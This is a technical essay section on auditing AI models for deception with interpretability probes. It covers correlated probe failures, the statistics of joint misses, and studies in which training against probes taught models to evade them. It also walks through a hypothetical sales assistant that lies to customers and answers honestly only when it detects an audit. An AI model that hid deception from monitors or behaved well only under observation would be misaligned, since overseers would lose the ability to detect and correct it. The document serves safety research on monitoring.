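Ten probes fit to the same labels are probably much closer to one check than to ten. If they are logistic regressions on the same layer, with the usual penalty on large coefficients, they will be practically identical, because the fitting problem has a single best solution whatever the random seed. Probes on different layers can differ, but they still learn from the same labels. Under Cundy and Gleave's criterion, an assistant that answers a question about the heater by changing the subject does not lie, because it never contradicts the log. If the labels follow that criterion, none of the ten probes will have been trained on an example of this evasion. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that two probes on one network, trained on the same data, had the most correlated failures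 of any pair of safeguards it tested, though barely more than its baseline predicted.

A sparse dictionary may contain thousands of features, but they all come from one training run on one set of activations. If the dictionary fails to reconstruct the part of the activations that matters, none of the features will represent it. The labels often all come from one model too. If that model labels a feature for withholding information as "polite sales talk", an auditor who searches the labels will overlook every assistant in which that feature is active.

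Probes and dictionaries can also fail together. Dung and Mai point out that some interpretability techniques may not work if dangerous behaviour has no stable internal representation. That would affect both probes and dictionaries, but not a test based only on the model's replies.

Whether a probe, a circuit test and a behavioural test count as three checks depends on the fault. If a layer that nobody examined determines the assistant's answer, the probe and the circuit test may both miss the fault, while a behavioural test can still catch the false answer. But if the assistant lies only to customers who mention a discount code, and no audit prompt contains one, all three will probably miss it because they use the same prompts. All three will probably also miss the fault if the assistant detects the audit and answers honestly throughout. The behavioural test then finds nothing, and a deception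 probe may find nothing either, because those replies are not deceptive. In that case, a probe for whether the model detects a test would be a more independent check than a second deception probe.

A weak check of a different kind can therefore add more evidence than another strong check of the same kind. Suppose the supplier already has a probe that misses 20% of unsafe assistants. Adding a similar probe, with a correlation of 0.65 between their misses, gives a joint miss rate of 14% and a likelihood ratio of 7. Adding an independent test that misses half of all unsafe assistants gives a joint miss rate of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 10. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques that fail more but in different ways.

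### What selection does to independence

Discarding flagged models is enough to make the remaining unsafe ones more alike. In the table above, a third check with a miss rate of 20% misses 49% of the unsafe assistants that passed the other two, because many of them are in the shared blind spot. The check is no worse than before, but the first two have already removed most of the easy cases. Knight and Leveson suspected the same kind of filtering in their students' programs.

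Retraining can also create new joint misses. In the earlier retraining example, 40 of the 1,000 assistants were still unsafe when all of them had passed: 20 that the audit missed at the start and 20 whose fault retraining concealed. Suppose the supplier has also held back a second check, which misses 20% of unsafe assistants independently of the first. If retraining affected only the first check, the second should miss 8 of the 40. But suppose half of the concealed faults moved to a part of the network that neither check examines. The second check then misses 16: those 10, 2 of the other concealed faults, and 4 of the original 20. Its miss rate has doubled to 40%, although nobody trained against it.

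Training can also make checks disagree more. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against one reward model lowered the average agreement between reward models, especially between those from different pretraining runs. This disagreement is useful because a held-out check can then detect what the check used in training misses. But the ensembles in the same study still shared the errors about lists and length, and training amplified them. The correlation between checks before selection is therefore a poor guide to their correlation afterwards. Finding out which effect is larger for probes requires experiments that train against some probes and hold others back.

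### Measuring independence from joint misses

To measure independence directly, an auditor could collect models with known faults, run every check on each one, and count how many pass them all. If three checks each miss 20% of 500 unsafe models, the expected number that pass all three is 4 if the checks are independent and 13 under the common-cause example.

Small samples put only a loose limit on how often unsafe models pass every check. If none of $m$ unsafe models does so, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$. For 20 models that is 14%, which guarantees a likelihood ratio of only 7, and for 100 models it is 3%. Supporting the 0.8% from the multiplication rule would take 373 models with no joint misses, but even if the checks were independent, a sample of that size would usually contain a few. Butler and Finelli made this objection to software redundancy in *The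 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at extremely low failure rates, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently.

The sample has to consist of separate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that treating every judge's vote as an independent observation can change a statistical conclusion. Counting a thousand transcripts from one model with a planted fault as a thousand unsafe models would be a similar mistake. If one team planted all the faults in the same way, the checks may also look more or less alike than they would on faults that arose by accident.

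Some joint misses will occur because the fault is subtle rather than because the checks share a blind spot. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) compares the number of joint failures among models with the number that shared difficulty alone would produce. It estimates each task's difficulty from how often the other models fail on it. An auditor could use the same method to distinguish the two causes, but all joint misses reduce the evidential weight of a clean result, whatever their cause.

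An auditor can also be wrong about which models are unsafe. If fine-tuning failed to plant the intended fault, the model is safe and passes every check, and the auditor wrongly records a joint miss. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the measure of quality look exactly like an error that all evaluators share. They suggest using two measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact test and a separate judge. For a planted fault, the auditor could confirm that the assistant recommends the heater when a customer asks about it, and separately have people read a sample of its other conversations.

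If the supplier retrains models against some of the checks, the auditor should repeat the count on models with known faults that have been through the same retraining. Any that become honest no longer belong in the sample, so someone has to determine, without relying on the checks, which ones are still unsafe.

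## Labels, rewards and gradients: how the signal reaches the model

A developer can use a deception probe in four ways, from least to most direct: to decide whether to retrain a model, to help label its training data, to score its replies during training, or as a term in the training loss. The more directly training responds to the probe, the more easily it can lower the probe's score without removing the deception. The repair and concealment rates therefore depend on how the developer uses the signal as well as on the signal itself.

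### What training can learn about the probe

Suppose the probe flags the sales assistant for recommending the heater, and the supplier fine-tunes it on honest product warnings. Each update makes those warnings more likely, and the probe plays no part in computing it. The probe influences the assistant only through the supplier, who picks the data and decides when to stop. If the audit reports only a pass or a fail, those decisions can carry at most one bit of information about the probe per round.

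Preference labels bring the signal into the training data. A labeller sees two replies, perhaps with a warning from the probe beside one of them, and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the assistant to favour the marked reply. Each label provides at most one bit of information. Researchers call the method off-policy because the assistant didn't write either reply. The assistant can learn whether labellers tend to prefer honest or dishonest replies, but training never tests whether a new wording from the assistant would pass.

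A developer can also train a reward model on the labels and then use it for reinforcement learning. This training is on-policy because the assistant writes the replies being scored. The labels partly depend on the probe, so the reward model may learn to roughly approximate the probe, and it can then score new replies many thousands of times during training.

A more direct method is to put the probe's score into the reward itself. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes reply $y$, and $R_\theta(y)$ the reward for that reply. The reward depends on $\theta$ if the probe reads the model's own activations. The expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y) R_\theta(y)$ over all replies, and its gradient is

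$$\underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes which replies are likely}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla R_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes the score of a given reply}}$$

The usual reinforcement learning methods for language models compute only the left-hand sum and treat the reward as a fixed number. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of research in this area, credits Taufeeque and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas* with showing that training therefore puts only indirect pressure on the activations to fool the probe, through the choice of replies. If the assistant writes sixteen replies about the heater and one of the dishonest ones happens to score 0.2, training makes that reply more likely. Training doesn't use any information about which change to the activations would have brought the other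 replies down to 0.2 as well, though the activations may still shift as a side effect.

A developer can rule out that side effect by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processes the new model's replies. The reward then doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the right-hand sum is zero and no shift in the new model's activations can change a score.

The most direct method is to add the probe's score to the loss and differentiate through it, which supplies the right-hand sum in full. To lower the heater reply's score from 0.97 to 0.03 on a linear probe, training has to reduce $w \cdot h + b$ from about 3.5 to −3.5. The smallest change to $h$ that does this is a shift of $7/|w|$ along the probe's vector $w$. The residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Cundy and Gleave used has 4,096 dimensions, so the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to $w$ could keep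 everything they contain about the fires.

### A lie detector that only helps with labels

Cundy and Gleave tested a setup in which the probe affects only the labels. They imagined a company with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive ones, who prefer the truth. The company trains the probe on a small set of expensive labels and runs it over the rest of the 65,000 pairs. An expensive labeller reviews every reply the probe flags.

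The labellers were simulated. A truthful reply had a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, and the chance that a labeller preferred the truthful reply was

$$P = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, a detected lie wins 12% of the time, but the paper reports 5%, which would require a reward of about −2. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models on these labels with either DPO or GRPO, an on-policy method in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and training favours those that a reward model scores above the group's average. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies to new prompts were deceptive, and its verdicts matched human ones on 91% of a sample.

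With GRPO, the deception rate depended sharply on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it caught during labelling. When sensitivity was below roughly 75%, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. One model trained at 57% sensitivity lied in 93% of its replies, while another trained at 95% sensitivity lied in 8%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed under 25% at realistic settings. A DPO model trained at 82% sensitivity lied in 15% of its replies.

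GRPO training evidently found the kinds of lie that the detector missed, because the models lied even when it caught two thirds of lies. Given the rewards, a model that couldn't tell which lies would pass should have become honest at every sensitivity above about 40%. Over all pairs, labellers prefer the lie more often than the truth only if the detector misses well over half of the lies. DPO seems to have learned only this average preference. At a sensitivity of 82%, the labels favour the lie in 17% to 23% of pairs, depending on which figure for detected lies is right, and the DPO model's 15% is close to that.

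The KL divergence penalty also mattered. GRPO penalises divergence from a reference model in proportion to $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to its starting point. At a sensitivity of about 70%, around 90% of replies were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. At about 90% sensitivity, $\beta$ made much less difference, and for DPO it made no significant difference. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports a similar effect in Taufeeque and colleagues' work, where the reward directly included a probe's score. A stronger KL penalty and a larger penalty for triggering the probe both made honest models more likely.

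The GRPO models were honest at high detector sensitivity, even though an undetected lie still received the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn that they were highly rewarded. When they gave GRPO a stronger reward model, trained on the true rewards, it generally produced more deception at the same sensitivity. The 75% threshold therefore depends on the reward model as well as the detector, and a developer with better reward models might need a more sensitive probe to get the same protection. Larger models also tend to make probes more accurate, which would counteract this effect. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but that range is narrow compared with current frontier models.

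Cundy and Gleave recommend a sensitivity above 90%, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty and a separate held-out monitor. High sensitivity brings more false alarms, off-policy methods usually produce worse models, and they doubt that frontier developers, who now use ever smaller KL penalties, would accept a strong one. The evidence comes from one dataset, whose test prompts resembled its training prompts, and from models that had already been through honesty training. The rates don't directly measure repair and concealment, because nobody had flagged these models as liars and then tried to repair them.

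### Probes as rewards for fewer hallucinations

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the probe supplies the reward itself. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. Having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro verify claims by web search for 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800 to run.

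The method uses four probes on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer.
2. Another estimates whether each claim is false. If it flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange.
3. Two reward probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the response resolved the error.
4. Training multiplies the reward probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which come from the original model acting as a judge, and makes high-scoring responses more likely.

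During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect its reward. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, says the gradient can't flow through the probes because they read a frozen copy, but ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't send the gradient through them anyway.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only part of that came from changing the model. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers:

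- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims unaided;
- 35 disappeared because the system inserted retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate;
- 13 disappeared because a retraction or correction dealt with the false claim itself.

The last two figures require the probes to keep running after training, with the model writing 32 responses to each flagged claim and the reward probes choosing among them. Much of the 35% reduction doesn't depend on training either. Goodfire reports that the untrained model achieved 24.9% in the same way when the system prompted it to correct itself. The 10% reduction is therefore the relevant figure for a probe's effect on a model's own behaviour. The trained model didn't achieve it by making fewer claims, since its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with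 63.6 before training.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They had the probes choose among 32 responses twice, once using the frozen model's activations and once using the trained model's. Gemini then judged the chosen responses, and the success rates were essentially the same. If training had taught the model to disguise its activations, the second set of choices should have been worse.

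This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. It comes from a single training run. A majority vote among the 32 responses decided whether to retract or correct, so the probes ranked only the responses that took the winning option. Choosing among 32 responses improved the trained model's results only slightly over taking one. Probes that had started to rank at random would have lost only that small gain, and the loss would have been easy to miss. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

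The probes that flag false claims never served as rewards, so they come closer to a held-out check. On the trained model, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.94 for the claim-rating probe before training, but that test was easier because Gemini, rather than another probe, marked out the claims. The two results therefore don't show whether training weakened the probe. Gemini also labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so both the reward and the evaluation could have missed false claims that Gemini tends to judge true, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

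The hallucination work probably went better than Cundy and Gleave's on-policy training partly because the incentives were very different. Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, while in the hallucination work a model that didn't know a fact could earn a good reward by admitting it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* offers the same explanation, that honest behaviour was easy for training to find. The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their models evaded it through what they wrote. The sales assistant is closer to Cundy and Gleave's case if the supplier also rewards it for sales, since an honest answer about the heater loses the sale.

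Other attempts to use internal signals as rewards have failed. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found a probe that identified correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added that probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) used sparse dictionary features to choose among a robot's possible actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on the features than random ones, but the robot was no more successful.

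### Should anyone train on interpretability?

In 2022, Yudkowsky warned about training against a detector of unaligned thoughts, writing that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule and called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". The rule lets developers train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools that analyse that process. He argues that developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and that training on them teaches the model to hide its thinking exactly where developers most need to see it.

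In February 2026, *Goodfire and training on interpretability* asked whether Goodfire was breaking this rule. The company's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, had set out its plans in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He concedes that differentiating through a probe makes the probe ineffective without changing the behaviour, but thinks other methods can avoid the problem. He suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the test remains an independent check. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, would suit training, which has to run them constantly. Developers could keep slower, more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model, for the final test. McGrath admits that these solutions are hypothetical and that developers would have to test them extensively before using them in a frontier model.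 He also notes that the two sets of tools may not be fully independent, because many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues for more research on using model internals in training (*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, 2026). All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, which might show, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to be worth protecting as a test.

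His most useful argument is that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. The probe has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well, but if there is also an honest way, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the honest way is to learn. This would explain why Cundy and Gleave's models evaded a moderately sensitive detector while Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of evasion. It also means that success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another where being honest makes it harder to do well.

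Critics who replied to Nanda said that the argument against training on internals rests on the value of keeping a detector out of training. If a model misbehaves, developers can look for evidence in its written reasoning, and if training has distorted that, in its activations. Once they have trained on the activations too, there may be nothing left to check. One critic also expected developers to adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that one kind of probe may fail while another keeps working, because interpretability isn't a single technique. Another commenter pointed out that a conventional reward model is close to a linear probe on a network's final layer, and that years of training with such models had not obviously ruined interpretability. That comparison is imperfect,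 because the reward model usually reads a network separate from the one being trained, as the probe on a frozen copy does.

Steven Byrnes accepts the case against simply training language models on interpretability but defends a different design in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. Byrnes thinks this works because failed predictions change beliefs while rewards change only desires, so the reward can't directly reshape the beliefs it depends on.

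The condition is that the reward must not update the representations the interpretability tool reads. An ordinary language model doesn't meet this condition, because the same weights produce both its picture of the world and its choice of words, and training changes them all together. One commenter suggested using such rewards to update only the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has weights that serve only that purpose.

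On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans available, one that triggers the alarm and a silent one that doesn't. Separating beliefs from desires keeps the reward from directly creating the silent plan. But if the system tries that plan by chance, it earns more than it would with the other, and training makes the silent plan more likely. The system could also reach the silent plan in small steps, because a partly silent plan may earn a partial reward. In the gradient given earlier, Byrnes's condition eliminates the right-hand sum but not the left-hand one. He still considers his design much less obviously doomed than ordinary language model training.

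The frozen copy in the hallucination work satisfies Byrnes's condition in a narrow sense, because the reward never changes the copy. But an auditor wants to examine the trained model, and the reward does change that model's activations. Those changes can still affect the audit, even though freezing the copy protects the reward from them.

Some people accept training on internals under conditions. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adopts a red line that it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, under which developers may train against some measures of alignment if they keep dissimilar ones for validation. It adds that similarity is hard to judge, since two measures may share a blind spot or may start to fail together only under training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that developers evaluate the version of the model from before the training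 on interpretability and release it alongside the new one. That would keep the audit uncontaminated, but the audit would miss any fault that arose during the later training, because it would cover only the earlier version.

### What developers say they do

Developers' public statements are mostly about monitoring. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment. He considers this more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

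Monitoring a training run differs from training on the monitor's output. But if engineers stop a run because an internal monitor flags it, change the data and restart, the monitor's signal still reaches the model, though by the least direct route.

An Anthropic risk report from early 2026 addresses this problem in a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk", and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, covers it under training monitoring. Anthropic later had Claude Mythos 5 review part of a risk report and published the model's criticisms. One criticism, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. If leaked text describes how an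 audit works, a model can learn about the audit as it learns any other fact, without a label, a reward or a gradient from the signal.

A contaminated signal also matters more when a developer relies on it more heavily. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had "experimented with" interpretability methods in its alignment assessment, including sparse autoencoder features. Nanda regarded such uses by Anthropic as experimental and thought its safety case did not depend on them. He also said he would be very surprised if frontier developers trained on model internals in the near future, because it would complicate highly optimised systems for an uncertain benefit. A commenter disagreed about the difficulty and estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days.

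Smaller developers may be the first to use interpretability signals in training. In July 2026 Goodfire opened a private test of Silico, a platform for training language models, and *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that the company used Silico to reproduce the hallucination method. Nanda thinks the most likely customers for such a service are companies that fine-tune open models, because there are many of them and they have less expertise. One example would be a company that supplies a shop's AI sales assistant.

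## Probes under training pressure

A supplier that trains its sales assistant against a deception probe can usually lower the probe's score. If the assistant still lies afterwards, the supplier needs to know whether only that probe has stopped working or the assistant's activations no longer reveal the lies at all. A broken probe is easy to replace, but no new linear probe will detect the lies if the activations don't reveal them.

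### The geometry of one direction

As before, a linear probe converts a score $s$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(s), \qquad s = w \cdot h + b$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags a reply when the score $s$ is above zero. The activations where $s = 0$ form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. An activation's distance from the boundary is $|s|/|w|$. Moving an activation any distance parallel to the boundary doesn't change its score.

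A random movement in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has only about 1/64 of its length along $w$, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. General training changes therefore have little effect on the probe's output, but training aimed at the probe can shift that output while changing very little else.

The simplest way for training to get deceptive replies past a fixed threshold is to lower every score by the same amount. Suppose the threshold is 0, deceptive replies score 3.5 on average and truthful ones −3.5, and training lowers every score by 7. The deceptive replies now average −3.5, so nearly all of them pass, and a clean result has almost no evidential weight. AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on how the probe ranks replies. The truthful replies now average −10.5, so moving the threshold to −7 would fully restore the probe's original performance.

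A new threshold can't undo a rotation. Suppose the activations of truthful and deceptive replies form two round, normally distributed clouds whose centres are $d'$ standard deviations apart, and the probe points from one centre to the other. If training turns the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ and the probe stays where it was, only the part of the gap that lies along $w$ affects the score. That part is $d'\cos\theta$, and the spread along $w$ is unchanged. The difference between the scores of a random deceptive reply and a random truthful one then has mean $d'\cos\theta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses this to predict how well an old probe should work on a new model:

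$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d' \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.92 after a rotation of 30°, 0.79 after 60° and 0.5 after 90°. Beyond 90° its AUROC is below 0.5, which means it ranks replies backwards. A large rotation could therefore explain the AUROC of 0.30 that *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found after 400 updates through a probe, but a uniform shift can't. A new probe fitted along the new line between the centres would score 0.95 at any angle.

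A property can also be readable along many directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimated the directions that distinguish one language from another in a model's activations and removed them. The accuracy of probes fitted before the removal sometimes fell almost to chance, but probes fitted afterward still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

### Three tests after training

An auditor can test three kinds of probe on a trained model:

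- **The original probe**, which training used. If it fails, the auditor learns only that this probe is no longer reliable.
- **A held-out probe**, fitted to the original model but kept out of training. If it still works when the original probe doesn't, training has evaded one probe without affecting the other.
- **A newly fitted probe**, which learns from labelled examples run through the trained model. If it works, the property is still linearly readable.

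A held-out probe can fail even if the model hasn't learned to evade it, because the activations may have shifted since the probe was fitted. Fitting a new probe accounts for that shift but requires new activations and reliable labels. Labels are easy to get for toxic language but harder for deception, because someone has to establish which replies are lies without relying on the old probe.

### Drift after ordinary fine-tuning

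Any fine-tuning changes activations, so probes can stop working even when nobody has trained against them. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC, 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine formula predicts. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes ignore.

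The probes' classifications were less stable than their rankings. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% of the same prompts on the reasoning models, a difference that AUROC alone would not have shown.

Other kinds of training damage probes more. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, even though the information was still there. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of each model and fitted a linear map, with an offset, between the two sets of activations. This restored the probes in all nine cases without new labels, although rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. An auditor who keeps a copy of the old model could use the same method.

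*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also found that old probes lost accuracy after ordinary updates and that retrained ones recovered most of it. Fine-tuning on privacy damaged probes for private information most. If fine-tuning generally does the most damage to probes for related concepts, a supplier who fine-tunes an assistant on honest product warnings should expect its deception probe to degrade more than its other probes, even if the supplier never trains on the probe's score.

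Sometimes even a newly fitted probe works less well after training. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text. Probes fitted to the base model still worked on the post-trained model when they read the tokens of the text, losing at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 by less than 0.02. But at the last token, where the model forms its answer, newly fitted probes became weaker in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. An auditor who probes only the last token may therefore conclude that a property has become harder to read when it is still clear a few tokens earlier.

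*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used probes on 18 models to detect errors in tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software. Among models with about 8 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was about 0.05 lower on those fine-tuned for tool use than on general chat models. The gap was larger between two models built on the same Llama base, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for the general model and 0.72 to 0.83 for the tool-tuned one. Drift can't explain these differences, because separate probes were fitted to each model.

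The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence than it appears because they made different kinds of errors. The general model got only 53% of its calls right, too few for the main analysis, and most of its errors were arguments of the wrong data type. The tool-tuned model got 84% right and made few errors of that kind, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to detect. Yeats and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

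### Three tests on a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz applied all three tests in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, reply to toxic internet comments. They labelled the replies with a text classifier and trained each probe on the average activation over 500 of them.

In the preference experiment, before training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. Either the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes chose the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to favour the less toxic of the two. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model learned to predict toxic comments, with the probe's output added to the loss as a penalty. This setup was meant for developers who want to train on unfiltered text without making a model more toxic.

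| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of original probes | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
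| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. All three kinds of preference training reduced this share, and the probes stayed accurate when probes had chosen the replies. Toxicity became hardest for the probes to detect when the text classifier had chosen the replies, although that training never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe detects to learn the probe's preferences, but can learn the text classifier's preferences without keeping them. They did not test this explanation.

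The fine-tuning penalty sent a gradient through the probe but had little effect on toxicity. The share of toxic replies was 35% instead of 38%, and making the penalty up to 1,000 times heavier did not consistently improve the result. When training used one probe, that probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, while a new probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered all the scores and left their order intact, in which case a new threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

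These numbers are rough. Each condition had only one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 replies, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. The 0.770 is also unexpectedly low, because a probe fitted to the new activations should do at least as well as the held-out probe, which scored 0.866. Noise or a shortage of toxic replies to fit the probe on could explain it.

The ten probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (an angle of about 76°), so evidently many directions separate toxic from harmless replies. But each probe had more coefficients than training examples, so some of the difference between their directions is probably noise. Probes that point in different directions can also still make some of the same errors.

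### Frozen and continuously updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, tested the most direct use of a probe, in which training differentiates through its score. The researchers used Mistral 7B, which had no safety training to speak of, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. At each of 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and training minimised

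$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max(0,\ 1 + s_t) + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the answers and $s_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$. The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or below. The second keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original's.

The researchers kept the probe frozen in one condition and updated it after every step in another, using the same 1,500 labelled texts but the current model's activations. They then measured harmfulness on 40 new prompts by having another model rate, from 0 to 1, how useful each answer would be to someone with harmful aims. The table gives the results for a single linear probe.

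| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness before training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Harmfulness with frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Harmfulness with updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| AUROC of new probe before training | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of new probe, frozen condition | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AUROC of new probe, updated condition | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Harmfulness fell to 0.01 and 0.05 when sixteen updated non-linear probes replaced the single linear probe. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against updated deception probes. Before training, its answers under pressure were consistent with its stated beliefs 47% of the time. This rose to 63% with linear probes and 70% with sets of sixteen non-linear probes. Newly trained probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

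The frozen probe failed because activations for harmful and harmless text shifted together against the direction of $w$ until the harmful ones crossed the boundary. The two groups stayed separable throughout. This shift lowered the loss because the loss penalises high scores on every answer and doesn't require a gap between harmful and harmless ones. When the researchers kept updating the probe, the boundary moved with the activations, so shifting them didn't lower the loss for long. The model then had two main ways to lower it, which were to make harmful and harmless text indistinguishable to a linear probe or to write answers that resemble the harmless examples. The high AUROC of the new probes suggests that the model mostly learned to write such answers. By the end, the updated probes had turned by up to 90° from where they started.

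The probes didn't specify what a good answer would look like, and the models' answers were strange. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a chicken recipe, explaining that a "bomb" dish is an exceptionally tasty one. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers, and many of Mistral's answers were broken text. The answers were better in the deception results, where Qwen stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise.

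The reduction in harmfulness was also easily undone. Further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against sixteen probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B, with conventional safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. If the supplier's retraining worked like this, an assistant could be honest during its audit and start lying again after a routine update.

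### Nanda's prediction about refitting

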